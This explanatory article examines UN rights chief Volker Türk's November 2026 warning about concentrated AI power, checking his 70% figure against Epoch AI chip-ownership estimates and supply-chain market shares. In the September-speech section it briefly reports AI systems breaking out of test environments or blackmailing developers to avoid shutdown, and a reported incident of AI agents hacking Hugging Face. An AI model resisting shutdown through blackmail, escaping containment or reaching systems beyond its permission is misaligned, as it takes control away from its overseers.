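# The UN rights chief's warning that AI is governed in an "almost mediaeval way"

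## What Volker Türk said in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave a speech in Geneva about who holds power over artificial intelligence (AI). He argued that a handful of men control much of what AI runs on, and that the world has no common rules to set the pace or direction of AI. He called this an "almost mediaeval" way to govern a technology. The words were his own, and no UN body voted on them. Euronews published *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026) in 13 languages the same afternoon.

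### The High Commissioner and the RightsX summit

The UN General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner in 1993. The High Commissioner leads the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), which describes itself in ITU's *The Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights* as the "principal UN entity" for promoting and protecting human rights. Türk, an Austrian lawyer who had spent most of his career with the UN's refugee agency, took the post in October 2022. In July 2026 he won a second four-year term despite opposition from Moscow and Washington, Farge reported for Reuters in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. According to IPS News, he is the first High Commissioner set to serve two full terms.

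The High Commissioner can investigate, publish findings, advise governments and urge them to act, but he cannot make law, impose a fine or order anyone to do anything. In *HRC63*, his address to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September, Türk (2026) said that an OHCHR team was investigating violations by both Israel and Hezbollah. He also asked Venezuela to let his staff into its places of detention and urged China to follow up on recommendations that his office had already made. Either government could ignore these requests. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that the Council, a body of 47 states, cannot bind states either.

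He has even less leverage over companies, because human rights treaties bind the states that sign them and reach companies mainly through those states' laws. The United States matters most for his AI agenda because it is home to most of the best-known AI developers, but it disengaged from the Council in 2025, and IPS News reports that its withdrawal of money from UN agencies has put OHCHR under serious strain.

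Türk spoke in November at RightsX, a summit on technology and human rights at which OHCHR organises sessions. The 2025 edition was about governing technology through human rights, according to Digital Watch's *RightsX Summit 2025*. The United Nations' event page, *RightsX Summit 2026 Side event 3*, lists the 2026 edition for 18 and 19 November at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. Not every speaker there is as alarmed as Türk. In UNESCO Chair at AUP's *RightsX Summit*, an account of one session, Professor Roda argues against treating machines and data as either infallible or the source of all society's problems.

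### Chips, data centres and the companies that own them

Türk's claims depend on a few technical terms. An AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a very large set of numbers that turns an input (a question, say) into an output. Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, images or code and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. Running the model means using the finished numbers to answer requests. Training a leading model occupies a great many machines for weeks or months. A single request takes very little computing by comparison, but requests arrive constantly from hundreds of millions of people.

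Both jobs need AI chips, which are processors that carry out very many simple calculations at once. Computing capacity, or compute, is the amount of calculation a stock of AI chips can do in a given time. The chips sit in data centres, warehouse-like buildings with heavy supplies of electricity and cooling. Anyone who cannot afford to build a data centre can rent computing from the owner of one, which is called a cloud service. Hyperscalers are companies that own very large data centres, and the five that matter here are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models.

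Türk's best-known figure concerns the hyperscalers, which own computing capacity, but his letters went to frontier developers. The two groups only partly overlap. Google owns data centres and builds frontier models, while OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models but rent much of their capacity from others.

### The speech

*AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Kitson, 2026), published on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, is the news agency AFP's report of the speech. It joins about ten quotations with AFP's own summary and is not a transcript, so the quotations may not be in the order Türk said them.

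In that account, Türk began by saying that AI sounds futuristic but that the story underneath is an old one about power. "A handful of men", he said, "still control much of the world's AI computing power, data and infrastructure", and there were "no common rules to pace or steer AI development". He said five technology companies owned more than 70% of global AI computing capacity, which he called a glaring democratic deficit. AFP's report does not name the five companies or give a source for the figure, though the five hyperscalers are the obvious candidates.

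A democratic deficit exists when people can neither choose nor remove those who make decisions on their behalf. Political scientists mostly use the term for public bodies, especially the European Union. Few people see a democratic deficit in shipping, although the public doesn't elect the owners of shipping lines. Applying the term to AI companies therefore requires a further premise, that whoever owns AI's computing capacity makes decisions that ought to belong to the public. Türk seems to spend much of the rest of the speech arguing for this premise.

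The sentence that made the headlines came next. The technology of the future, Türk said, is "governed in an almost mediaeval way: by a select few", with virtually no checks, balances, participation or accountability. AFP's report has no definitions from him, but the four words have fairly settled meanings in politics:

- A check is a power to stop a decision.
- A balance is a rival power of comparable weight.
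- Participation gives the people affected a say before the decision.
- Accountability means that someone has to answer for it afterwards.

An arrangement can have one of these and lack the others. For instance, a company that faces lawsuits over its product is accountable to some degree, even if no outsider had a say in the product's design. Türk qualified his claim with the word "virtually", though it is hard to say by how much.

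Türk said history shows that where so few hold so much power, ordinary people's rights and freedoms are "the first to suffer". He said AI increasingly controls people's lives, often without their knowledge, and can distort public debate in "subtle, insidious ways". He also warned that biased algorithms, which systematically treat some groups worse than others, can reproduce injustice on an industrial scale.

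His gravest warning concerned transport, food and healthcare, which increasingly depend on digital systems. He said the day may not be far off when AI can shut down the essential services of a whole community or country, "either on its own or in the wrong hands". An AI system might act outside its operators' control, or a person or government might turn a system that follows instructions into a weapon. Safety testing could catch the first problem, but it would do little about an owner who decides to switch a service off.

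Türk gave no probability that AI would cause civilisation to collapse, but asked "who decides what chances we take?" He was still optimistic that people would eventually challenge unchecked power. He thought the democratic deficit would become a deficit of trust, and cited young people who already go offline to regain control of their lives.

Türk's proposals were fairly general. He said AI's benefits should be shared equitably, which would take regulation and accountability as well as goodwill from technology companies. He pointed out that a bottle of milk cannot get to a shop without layers of testing, rules and regulations, so for AI it was "a no-brainer that you need some form of regulation". He also suggested including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in models' training.

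The milk comparison supports testing AI in principle but leaves open what to test for. Most societies accept that a producer must show a product is safe before selling it, and they do not waive the rule for producers who are inventive or in a hurry. But a dairy inspector has a short list of known hazards and an established test for each. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI model, since much of the harm depends on what people use it for, and some bad behaviour may not show up in a test. The comparison is also a weak precedent for the "common rules" that Türk wants, because governments mostly write and enforce food law country by country.

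### How the message developed

Parts of the speech were at least a year old. In November 2025, Türk told the UN's forum on business and human rights that courts in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia had found companies accountable for human rights abuses (UN News, 2025). He also announced an OHCHR helpdesk to advise governments and companies. Around the same time, he warned that generative AI, which produces text and images, could become a modern-day Frankenstein's monster. Kurdistan24's *UN Rights Chief Warns Generative AI Could Become “A Modern-Day Frankenstein's Monster”*, in a passage taken from AFP, quotes him as saying that when powerful technology companies introduce such tools, "human rights can be the first casualty". The line about ordinary people's rights in the RightsX speech nearly repeats this.

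Türk was calmer in February 2026, in an interview with UN News (2026) at the AI summit in India. He called AI a tool and said its makers should develop it on the basis of risk assessments. People use such tools to exercise power, "for good but also for bad", he said, and human rights supply the framework. He put the risks of inequity and bias first. He already mentioned men, arguing that if only men develop AI, they will build unconscious bias into it. By the autumn, his complaint had shifted from skewed products to who rules.

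In between, on 18 June, he published a report on what international human rights law requires of states throughout the life of an AI system. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report's central idea is human rights due diligence. This means that an organisation looks for the harm its activities may do to people's rights, acts to prevent it, and accounts for the result.

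Türk's tone changed in his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September. Most of the thirty-minute speech was about wars, repression and discrimination, with one short passage on AI. "A handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI", Türk said, and their talk of freedom meant little more than "the freedom to exploit our data". Like some people inside the industry, he feared that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. He called a system "too powerful" if it breaks out of its test environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Farge reports that Türk's spokeswoman referred to a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face.

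Türk asked for three things "at a minimum": red lines (agreed limits on what AI may do or be able to do), independent verification (checks by someone the company does not control), and much closer cooperation on security within the industry.

In September, Türk also welcomed the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI and its scientific panel, and praised the European Commission for its steps on platform accountability and South Korea for its steps on AI governance. The phrase "no common rules" in his speech ten weeks later most plausibly means that countries share no rules. He can hardly have meant that no rules exist anywhere, since he had just praised South Korea's AI governance.

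Türk also changed his wording about the men. He had earlier said they had almost unlimited power over AI, which is hard to confirm or refute. In November he said they control "much of" the computing power, data and infrastructure, a more modest claim that is much easier to check.

Press reports differ on whether Türk named companies in September. The Next Web reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The News International's *UN rights chief names 4 AI giants* (2026) adds Google. Farge wrote that he spoke of the men "without naming any", and the Norwegian agency NTB reported the same in Digi.no's *FNs menneskerettssjef advarer*.

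Türk named no AI company in the speech, although The News International reports that he named Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the transcript, he goes straight from the "handful of men" to their talk of freedom. The transcript is automatic and has obvious slips (it gives Israel and Palestine a "22 state solution"), but the UN's edited version, UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, has no company names either. The News International's error may well have come from the Reuters report, which says that Türk named nobody and then immediately gives its own list of the top AI companies, with the same four names.

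### The letter to AI companies

In his September speech, Türk promised to write to AI companies within days and urge them to take the steps within their control. The letter followed on 14 September. He sent it to countries as well as AI developers and shared it with the media, according to an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026). He wrote that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change".

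The UN's news service summarized Türk's position in *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), published by Global Issues. Türk called voluntary self-regulation by frontier developers "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted the countries that host these companies to make them report serious incidents, to verify what their models can do, and to require human rights due diligence. He said China and the United States in particular "need to align their approaches" so that their competition does not turn into a race to the bottom. He rejected the industry's argument that safety protections slow innovation. He also wrote that no company should "decide by itself which risks the world must accept", a concern he returned to later when he asked who decides what chances we take.

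Most of these demands apply to governments. The letter's requests to the companies are less clear. In November Türk described the letter only as a call for effective safeguards "before it is too late".

No company appears to have answered Türk in public. The closest thing to a reply was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published two days before Türk's letter. Amodei argued that companies should continue to develop AI but take the time needed to put sufficient safeguards in place. He proposed third-party evaluation of models, more coordination between companies, and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with his proposal, but this was not a response to the UN. Türk welcomed the essay in his letter and added that governments must urgently regulate as well. In November he regretted that no common rules exist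 to "pace or steer" AI, repeating Amodei's verb "pace", perhaps by coincidence.

### The separate claims in the speech

The RightsX speech runs together several claims that call for quite different evidence.

| What Türk claims | What can test it |
|---|---|
| Five companies own more than 70% of AI computing capacity | Estimates of chip sales and of who holds the chips |
| A few also control AI's data and infrastructure | Market shares, and the findings of courts and competition authorities |
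| The few are a "handful of men" | Company filings on voting rights, boards and founders' shares |
| Ordinary people's rights suffer first | Documented cases, experiments and surveys |
| Common rules are missing, as are nearly all checks, balances, participation and accountability | The texts of laws, treaties and company policies, and the record of enforcement |
| The arrangement is almost "mediaeval" | Historians' work on how medieval rulers held power and who could restrain them |

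Some of these claims could be true and others false. The 70% figure could be right even if many people share control of the five companies, or if courts and regulators restrain them more than Türk suggests. Even if the figure is too high, the worry about accountability could still be justified, since a company with a tenth of the world's chips can do a lot of damage.

The warning about critical infrastructure is harder to test than anything in the table because it is a forecast. Past failures and shutdowns can show that such an event is possible and how bad it might be, but not that it will happen soon.

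## Estimates of who owns and uses the world's AI chips

Türk's figure of more than 70% matches an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It is not known whether Türk took his figure from this estimate.

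The five companies' holdings differ widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of a world total of roughly 20 million. Almost 4 million of those are TPUs, chips that Google designs for itself and, through 2025, rented out but did not sell. Meta owned about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Everyone else owned far less. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (young cloud companies that specialise in AI), had about 850,000, or 4% of the total. All mainland Chinese companies together had bought just over 5% through official channels, less than any of the biggest American hyperscalers.

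In announcements dated April 2026, Epoch put the five companies' share at "over two-thirds", "over 70%" and 71%, which all fit the same estimate. That month it also corrected a bookkeeping error, which Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes under 15 April. Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, so it counted them twice and added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the world total. If the five companies owned 14.2 million, the correction raised their share from 68% of 21 million to 71% of 20 million. Another figure, 60%, is the five companies' share of Nvidia's chips alone. Their share of all AI chips is higher because Google and Amazon own all the chips they design themselves.

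The rise from 63% to 71% is less certain than the 71% figure itself. Epoch tracks Google's TPUs only from 2023 onward, so its total for early 2024 omits older chips that belonged to a hyperscaler. The hyperscalers' true share in early 2024 was therefore probably somewhat above 63%, and the rise since then somewhat smaller than eight percentage points.

### From chip sales to owners

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI has to work out who owns them from company accounts. As its *Methodology* explains, Epoch first estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have produced for the market or for themselves. It combines the makers' reported revenue with press and analysts' reports on the average price of each chip, then checks the result against any volumes the companies have disclosed.

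Next it assigns the chips to owners. The chips that Google and Amazon design are easy to assign because both companies kept theirs through 2025. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips are hard to assign because they make up most of the world's AI computing capacity and the company sells to many customers, often through server makers. Nvidia does not publish a list of buyers, but it has told investors several times that a few very large customers account for about half of its data centre revenue.

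Financial analysts have tried to break down that half by company. In January 2025, Bloomberg estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google's parent company, Alphabet, 5.6%. The research firm Omdia counted chips bought in 2024 and found a similar pattern, with Microsoft buying 485,000 and Meta, in second place, 224,000. Epoch averages the two sources, but it has no comparable figures for most of 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity as the year before, so it has to extrapolate.

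Epoch's estimate for Meta shows how much these figures depend on judgement. The analysts' figures imply that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, which is hard to believe of a company rushing to build AI data centres. Epoch therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It settled on 21% for Microsoft, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

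Hyperscalers' share of chips is slightly larger than their share of revenue, because big buyers get discounts. Suppose they make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else. The average price is then 95% of the full price while theirs is 90%, so each dollar buys them 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, times as many chips as it would at the average price. With a 5% discount, the factor is 1.03. Epoch multiplies the hyperscalers' chip counts by a factor in this range.

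In the last step, Epoch makes different chips comparable by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations (simple calculations on low-precision numbers) that each chip can do per second by the peak for Nvidia's H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Epoch runs the whole calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median result.

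### How wrong the 71% could be

The allocation of Nvidia's chips among owners is the largest source of doubt. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If Epoch's estimate of the five companies' share of those chips is off by five percentage points, about 650,000 H100-equivalents are credited to the wrong owners, and the 71% figure would change by about three points. The evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as "more than 70%". "Between two-thirds and three-quarters" would be safer and would support Türk's argument equally well.

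The unit of measurement has a limited effect on the five companies' estimated share. Converting chips by peak speed ignores memory, networking and software, which also affect how useful a chip is in practice. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training models and less so for other work. Its *Inference Performance Index*, published in November 2026, accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An inaccurate rating would matter most obviously for Google's TPUs, which make up a large part of the total. But if each TPU were worth only half its rating, the five companies would still own 12.2 million of 18 million units, or 68%.

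Epoch also leaves out the custom chips that Meta and Microsoft make for themselves. There are few of these compared with Google's and Amazon's, and including them would raise the share slightly.

Epoch uses "ownership" informally to mean control of the chips, and it tells readers not to use its numbers to value anyone's assets. Outside investors own part of some data centres that Epoch credits to a single technology company, and lenders may hold the chips as collateral. A strict legal count would probably give the hyperscalers less than 71%. Microsoft also rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, and Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave. The five companies' share would be higher than 71% if it included all the capacity they can use, whether owned or rented.

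American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Most appear to have passed through server makers and small cloud companies in Asia. The world total already included these chips under "Other", so counting them as China's raises its share without changing the hyperscalers'.

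A more serious limitation is that the figure is old. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final, and at the end of November its published estimate still stopped at December 2025. Capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that pace, the world's stock would have reached about 50 million H100-equivalents by the time Türk spoke, and the estimate would leave out more than half of it.

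The five companies' share of AI chips would have fallen to about 64% if they took 60% of the newer chips, or risen to about 73% if they took 75%. Some evidence points to a fall. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, and Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs, which ends Google's position as their only owner. But TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and most of those presumably went to Google. It is reasonable to guess that the five companies owned a large majority of AI chips in November 2026, but nobody has shown that their share was above 70%.

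### Who uses the chips

Owners do not use all of their chips themselves. All five except Meta run large cloud businesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest customers. Epoch counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates how much computing the frontier developers had for research, training and running models as of December 2025. The right-hand column gives the range that Epoch thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true number.

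| Frontier developer | Capacity in use (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The range for SpaceXAI, the former xAI and now part of the rocket company SpaceX, is narrow because nearly all its capacity sits in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. The ranges for the divisions of Google and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for other work. Google says that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, but outsiders can only guess how the other half is split between DeepMind and products such as its recommendation systems. Meta likewise uses many of its chips to choose the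 posts and advertisements people see.

The evidence for OpenAI is better because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch converts power into computing capacity. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, calculates how many of each kind that much power could run, and adds up their speeds. As a check, Epoch estimated capacity from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

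The estimate for Anthropic has a weaker basis because it relies on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, sent to its own investors. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. Information about the Amazon data centres that serve Anthropic is consistent with a total above 1 million.

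The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's capacity depends on how many chips were running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but they record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server builder, and the servers must still be assembled, shipped, installed and connected to power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the share under two assumptions. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers used 38% of them. If chips take two quarters, 12 million were running and the developers used 51%.

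A few months make such a difference because sales were growing so fast that a large share of all the chips ever sold were recent sales. Epoch uses the shorter delay as its reference case, and CoreWeave's installation times lend this some support. The company said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it was finishing within weeks. But CoreWeave counts from when the hardware arrives, which may be some time after Nvidia books the sale.

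The developers' own numbers are also uncertain. The five developers' combined share would be 27% if all of them were at the bottom of their ranges and 16 million chips were running, and 73% if all were at the top and 12 million were running. Neither extreme is likely, since the errors would all have to be in the same direction. When cloud companies offer Anthropic's models to their own customers, Epoch counts the chips used as Anthropic's, but it does not do the same for OpenAI's models at Microsoft. Including those chips could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total and bring the five developers' share to about 41% in the reference case. Epoch's judgement in May that the five "probably" used less than half still looks right, though not by a comfortable margin.

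### Why OpenAI and Anthropic rent

OpenAI and Anthropic most likely rent their chips because of the cost of buying them. A leading Nvidia chip costs upwards of $30,000. Matching OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would have taken about 700,000 chips, even if all of them were the newest generation, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Those chips would have cost more than $20 billion, before buildings, cooling or power supply. OpenAI's whole cloud bill for that year was $16.3 billion, and Anthropic's revenue was $4.5 billion. Microsoft made capital investments of about $110 billion in 2025 and Google about $90 billion, using profits from businesses that existed long before ChatGPT. Renting let OpenAI and Anthropic at least quadruple their computing power in a year without first raising the money to buy the chips.

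The arrangement gives the owners some power over the developers, but the owners also depend on the developers. Oracle sent around half of the Nvidia chips it bought in the first three quarters of 2025 to a single campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. Losing that customer would cost Oracle a lot of money. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so an owner cannot simply take the chips back when it gets a better offer.

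Competitors also rent from one another. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had built to train its own models, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Either company could be said to control the building, since SpaceXAI can decide whether to renew the contract and Anthropic decides which models to train there and what to release.

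Of the five hyperscalers and the five frontier developers in the table, only Google and Meta appear on both lists. Together, the lists name eight companies that own a large part of the world's chips or build frontier models with them, a number that still loosely fits the word "handful".

### How the developers' share could grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the chips running at the end of 2025 if the delay was one quarter, and about 24% if it was two. Epoch gives a simple illustration of how their share might grow, in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple theirs every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's capacity triples. Their share after *t* years would be 20% × (4/3)^*t*, so it would double in about 2.4 years and reach 84% after five.

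This calculation can't be extended much further, because in just over five and a half years the two companies would be using every AI chip on Earth, and soon afterwards more than exist. Long before then, their growth would depend on how fast manufacturers can produce chips, because there would be little spare capacity left to take from other users. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the spare capacity was gone, the leading developers would need that spending to more than double every year to keep quadrupling, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

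The result is also very sensitive to the growth rates, which rest on two or three years of data. If the two companies grew by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of four, doubling their share would take four and a half years. If they kept quadrupling while the world's capacity grew by a factor of only 2.5, it would take a year and a half. Estimates of the world's growth have come down. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measured the capacity added each quarter and found a factor of 2.5 a year. These are different quantities, but if additions grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the total cannot keep tripling for long.

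Still, use seems more likely than not to become more concentrated, at least for the next year or two. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. The hyperscalers' capital spending was growing more slowly, by about 70% a year. A regulator who watched only the ownership figures would miss this change in use, because ownership could stay the same or even spread out a little, as it will if Anthropic takes delivery of the chips it has ordered.

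### Where the chips are

Estimates of who owns the chips do not show where they are, since American companies build data centres abroad and foreign companies rent space in America. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate location. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, in which a factory mounts the finished chip and connects it to its memory, so trade statistics give some idea of where they go next. The best current estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China makes itself), and 18% in the rest of the world.

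The American share appears to be rising. 何 (2026) reported from Taipei, in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, that the United States took 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of them are slower models, partly because of the export controls. Liang (2026) found, in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, that three of the 60 largest data centres are Chinese. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

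The 72% in the United States and the 71% that the five companies own overlap heavily, but they are not the same chips, and the two figures are similar by coincidence. The 72% includes American data centres that belong to CoreWeave and SpaceX, and it leaves out whatever Google or Microsoft has built in Europe or Asia.

Customs data also have weaknesses. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. Still, the trade records suggest that China has about a tenth of the world total, which is close to the ownership figure for Chinese companies once the median estimate of smuggled chips is added to their official purchases. Neither method counts the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow.

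Where the chips are may matter as much for Türk's purposes as who owns them. In September he asked China and the United States in particular to align their approaches, and these two countries host more than four-fifths of the world's capacity. A rule on data centres would reach most of the world's AI chips if both countries adopted it, but fewer than one in five if every other government adopted it without them. Other governments could still regulate what companies sell to their citizens, wherever the chips are.

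### Companies and the people who run them

The evidence strongly supports Türk on the question of companies. Five companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and five frontier developers, two of them part of those same companies, use perhaps 40%. No plausible correction to Epoch's data would show a widely dispersed industry.

Türk spoke of a handful of men, but none of these data show which people control the companies. Google would hold the same quarter of the world's chips whether one founder could outvote all the other shareholders or millions of pension savers chose the board. Epoch does not try to find out who can appoint a company's directors or overrule its chief executive. That depends on voting rights and boards, which companies have to describe in their filings.

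## Market records and competition rulings on data, cloud services and chip supply

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI chips, but these companies depend on suppliers. One company builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Another uses those machines to make chips, usually to someone else's design. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres, and undersea cables carry requests and answers between countries. Market shares at each step are a rough test of Türk's claim that a few men control much of AI's infrastructure, but his claim about data needs different evidence.

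| Step | Largest suppliers or users | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing advanced chips | ASML | 100% | Suppliers of extreme ultraviolet machines, 2026 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | 73% | Revenue of contract chipmakers, first quarter of 2026 |
| Chip design | Nvidia | About two-thirds | Computing capacity of all AI chips sold or deployed by the end of 2025 |
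| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 67% | Business spending on cloud infrastructure, second quarter of 2026 |
| Undersea cables | Mainly Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft | Nearly three-quarters | International bandwidth in use, 2023 |

### Machines, factories and chip designs

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet light, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. The light's very short wavelength lets manufacturers print finer circuits than older machines can, and nearly all leading AI chips depend on it. ASML's position as sole supplier is the firmest figure in the table because establishing it only requires counting suppliers. *ASML's Q4 Bookings Double Estimates*, an investor news item from Rallies, puts the company's share of all chip-printing machines lower, at roughly 90%, because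 Nikon and Canon still sell older types. It puts the price of ASML's top models at €320 million to €400 million each. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and has never let it ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

Analysts' estimates of market share vary widely for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts its share of contract chipmakers' revenue at 73% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 69% at the end of 2024. Samsung, its nearest rival, had about 7%. Focus Taiwan reports an estimate of 69.9% for 2025 from the research firm TrendForce. But Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, forecasts 44% for 2026, because IDC uses a wider definition of the market that includes chip packaging and the output of companies like Intel that make their own chips.

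These figures combine AI chips with chips for phones, cars and washing machines, where TSMC has more competition. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use TSMC for their AI chips. The main exception is Huawei, which relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. TSMC's share of AI chips must therefore be well above 73%.

TSMC's challengers Intel and Samsung both released chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) did not expect TSMC's first until the third quarter. But those chips were processors for laptops and phones, and winning orders for the far larger chips in AI data centres takes much more. For now, demand exceeds what the factories can make. Zeng reports that TSMC's most advanced established production lines are full and that it has raised prices by more than 5%. The shortage lets TSMC decide which customers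 wait, but also gives them a reason to pay for a second supplier.

Nvidia's position in chip design looks less secure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, but Google is rapidly adding its own chips. Buyers may well gain from this competition. But Nvidia's strongest rivals are Google and Amazon, two of its biggest customers, so a fall in its share would probably give the hyperscalers more of the supply chain. It would not reduce anyone's dependence on TSMC, which makes the chips for both Nvidia and these rivals.

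### Cloud services and cables

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Synergy Research Group estimate reported in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. That spending includes ordinary storage and databases as well as AI.

Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows the combined market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rising slowly, from 61% to 63% in two years, while quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to $107 billion. The later jump to 67% is harder to explain. Over the year to mid-2026, Amazon lost two percentage points and Google gained two, so Microsoft would have to account for nearly all of the increase. That is possible, but Synergy may also have changed what it counts.

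New companies have entered the cloud market, and some have grown quickly. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue within two years. It joined the ten largest providers but still had only 1.3% of the market.

The evidence on undersea cables is older. TeleGeography, a firm that tracks them, found that large technology companies used less than a tenth of international bandwidth before 2012 and nearly three-quarters by 2023. Their share of ownership is lower than their share of traffic, because telecoms companies own or share many of the cables. Cables also give companies less power over AI than chips do, because training happens inside data centres and sending a written answer takes very little bandwidth.

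### The UK inquiry into cloud services

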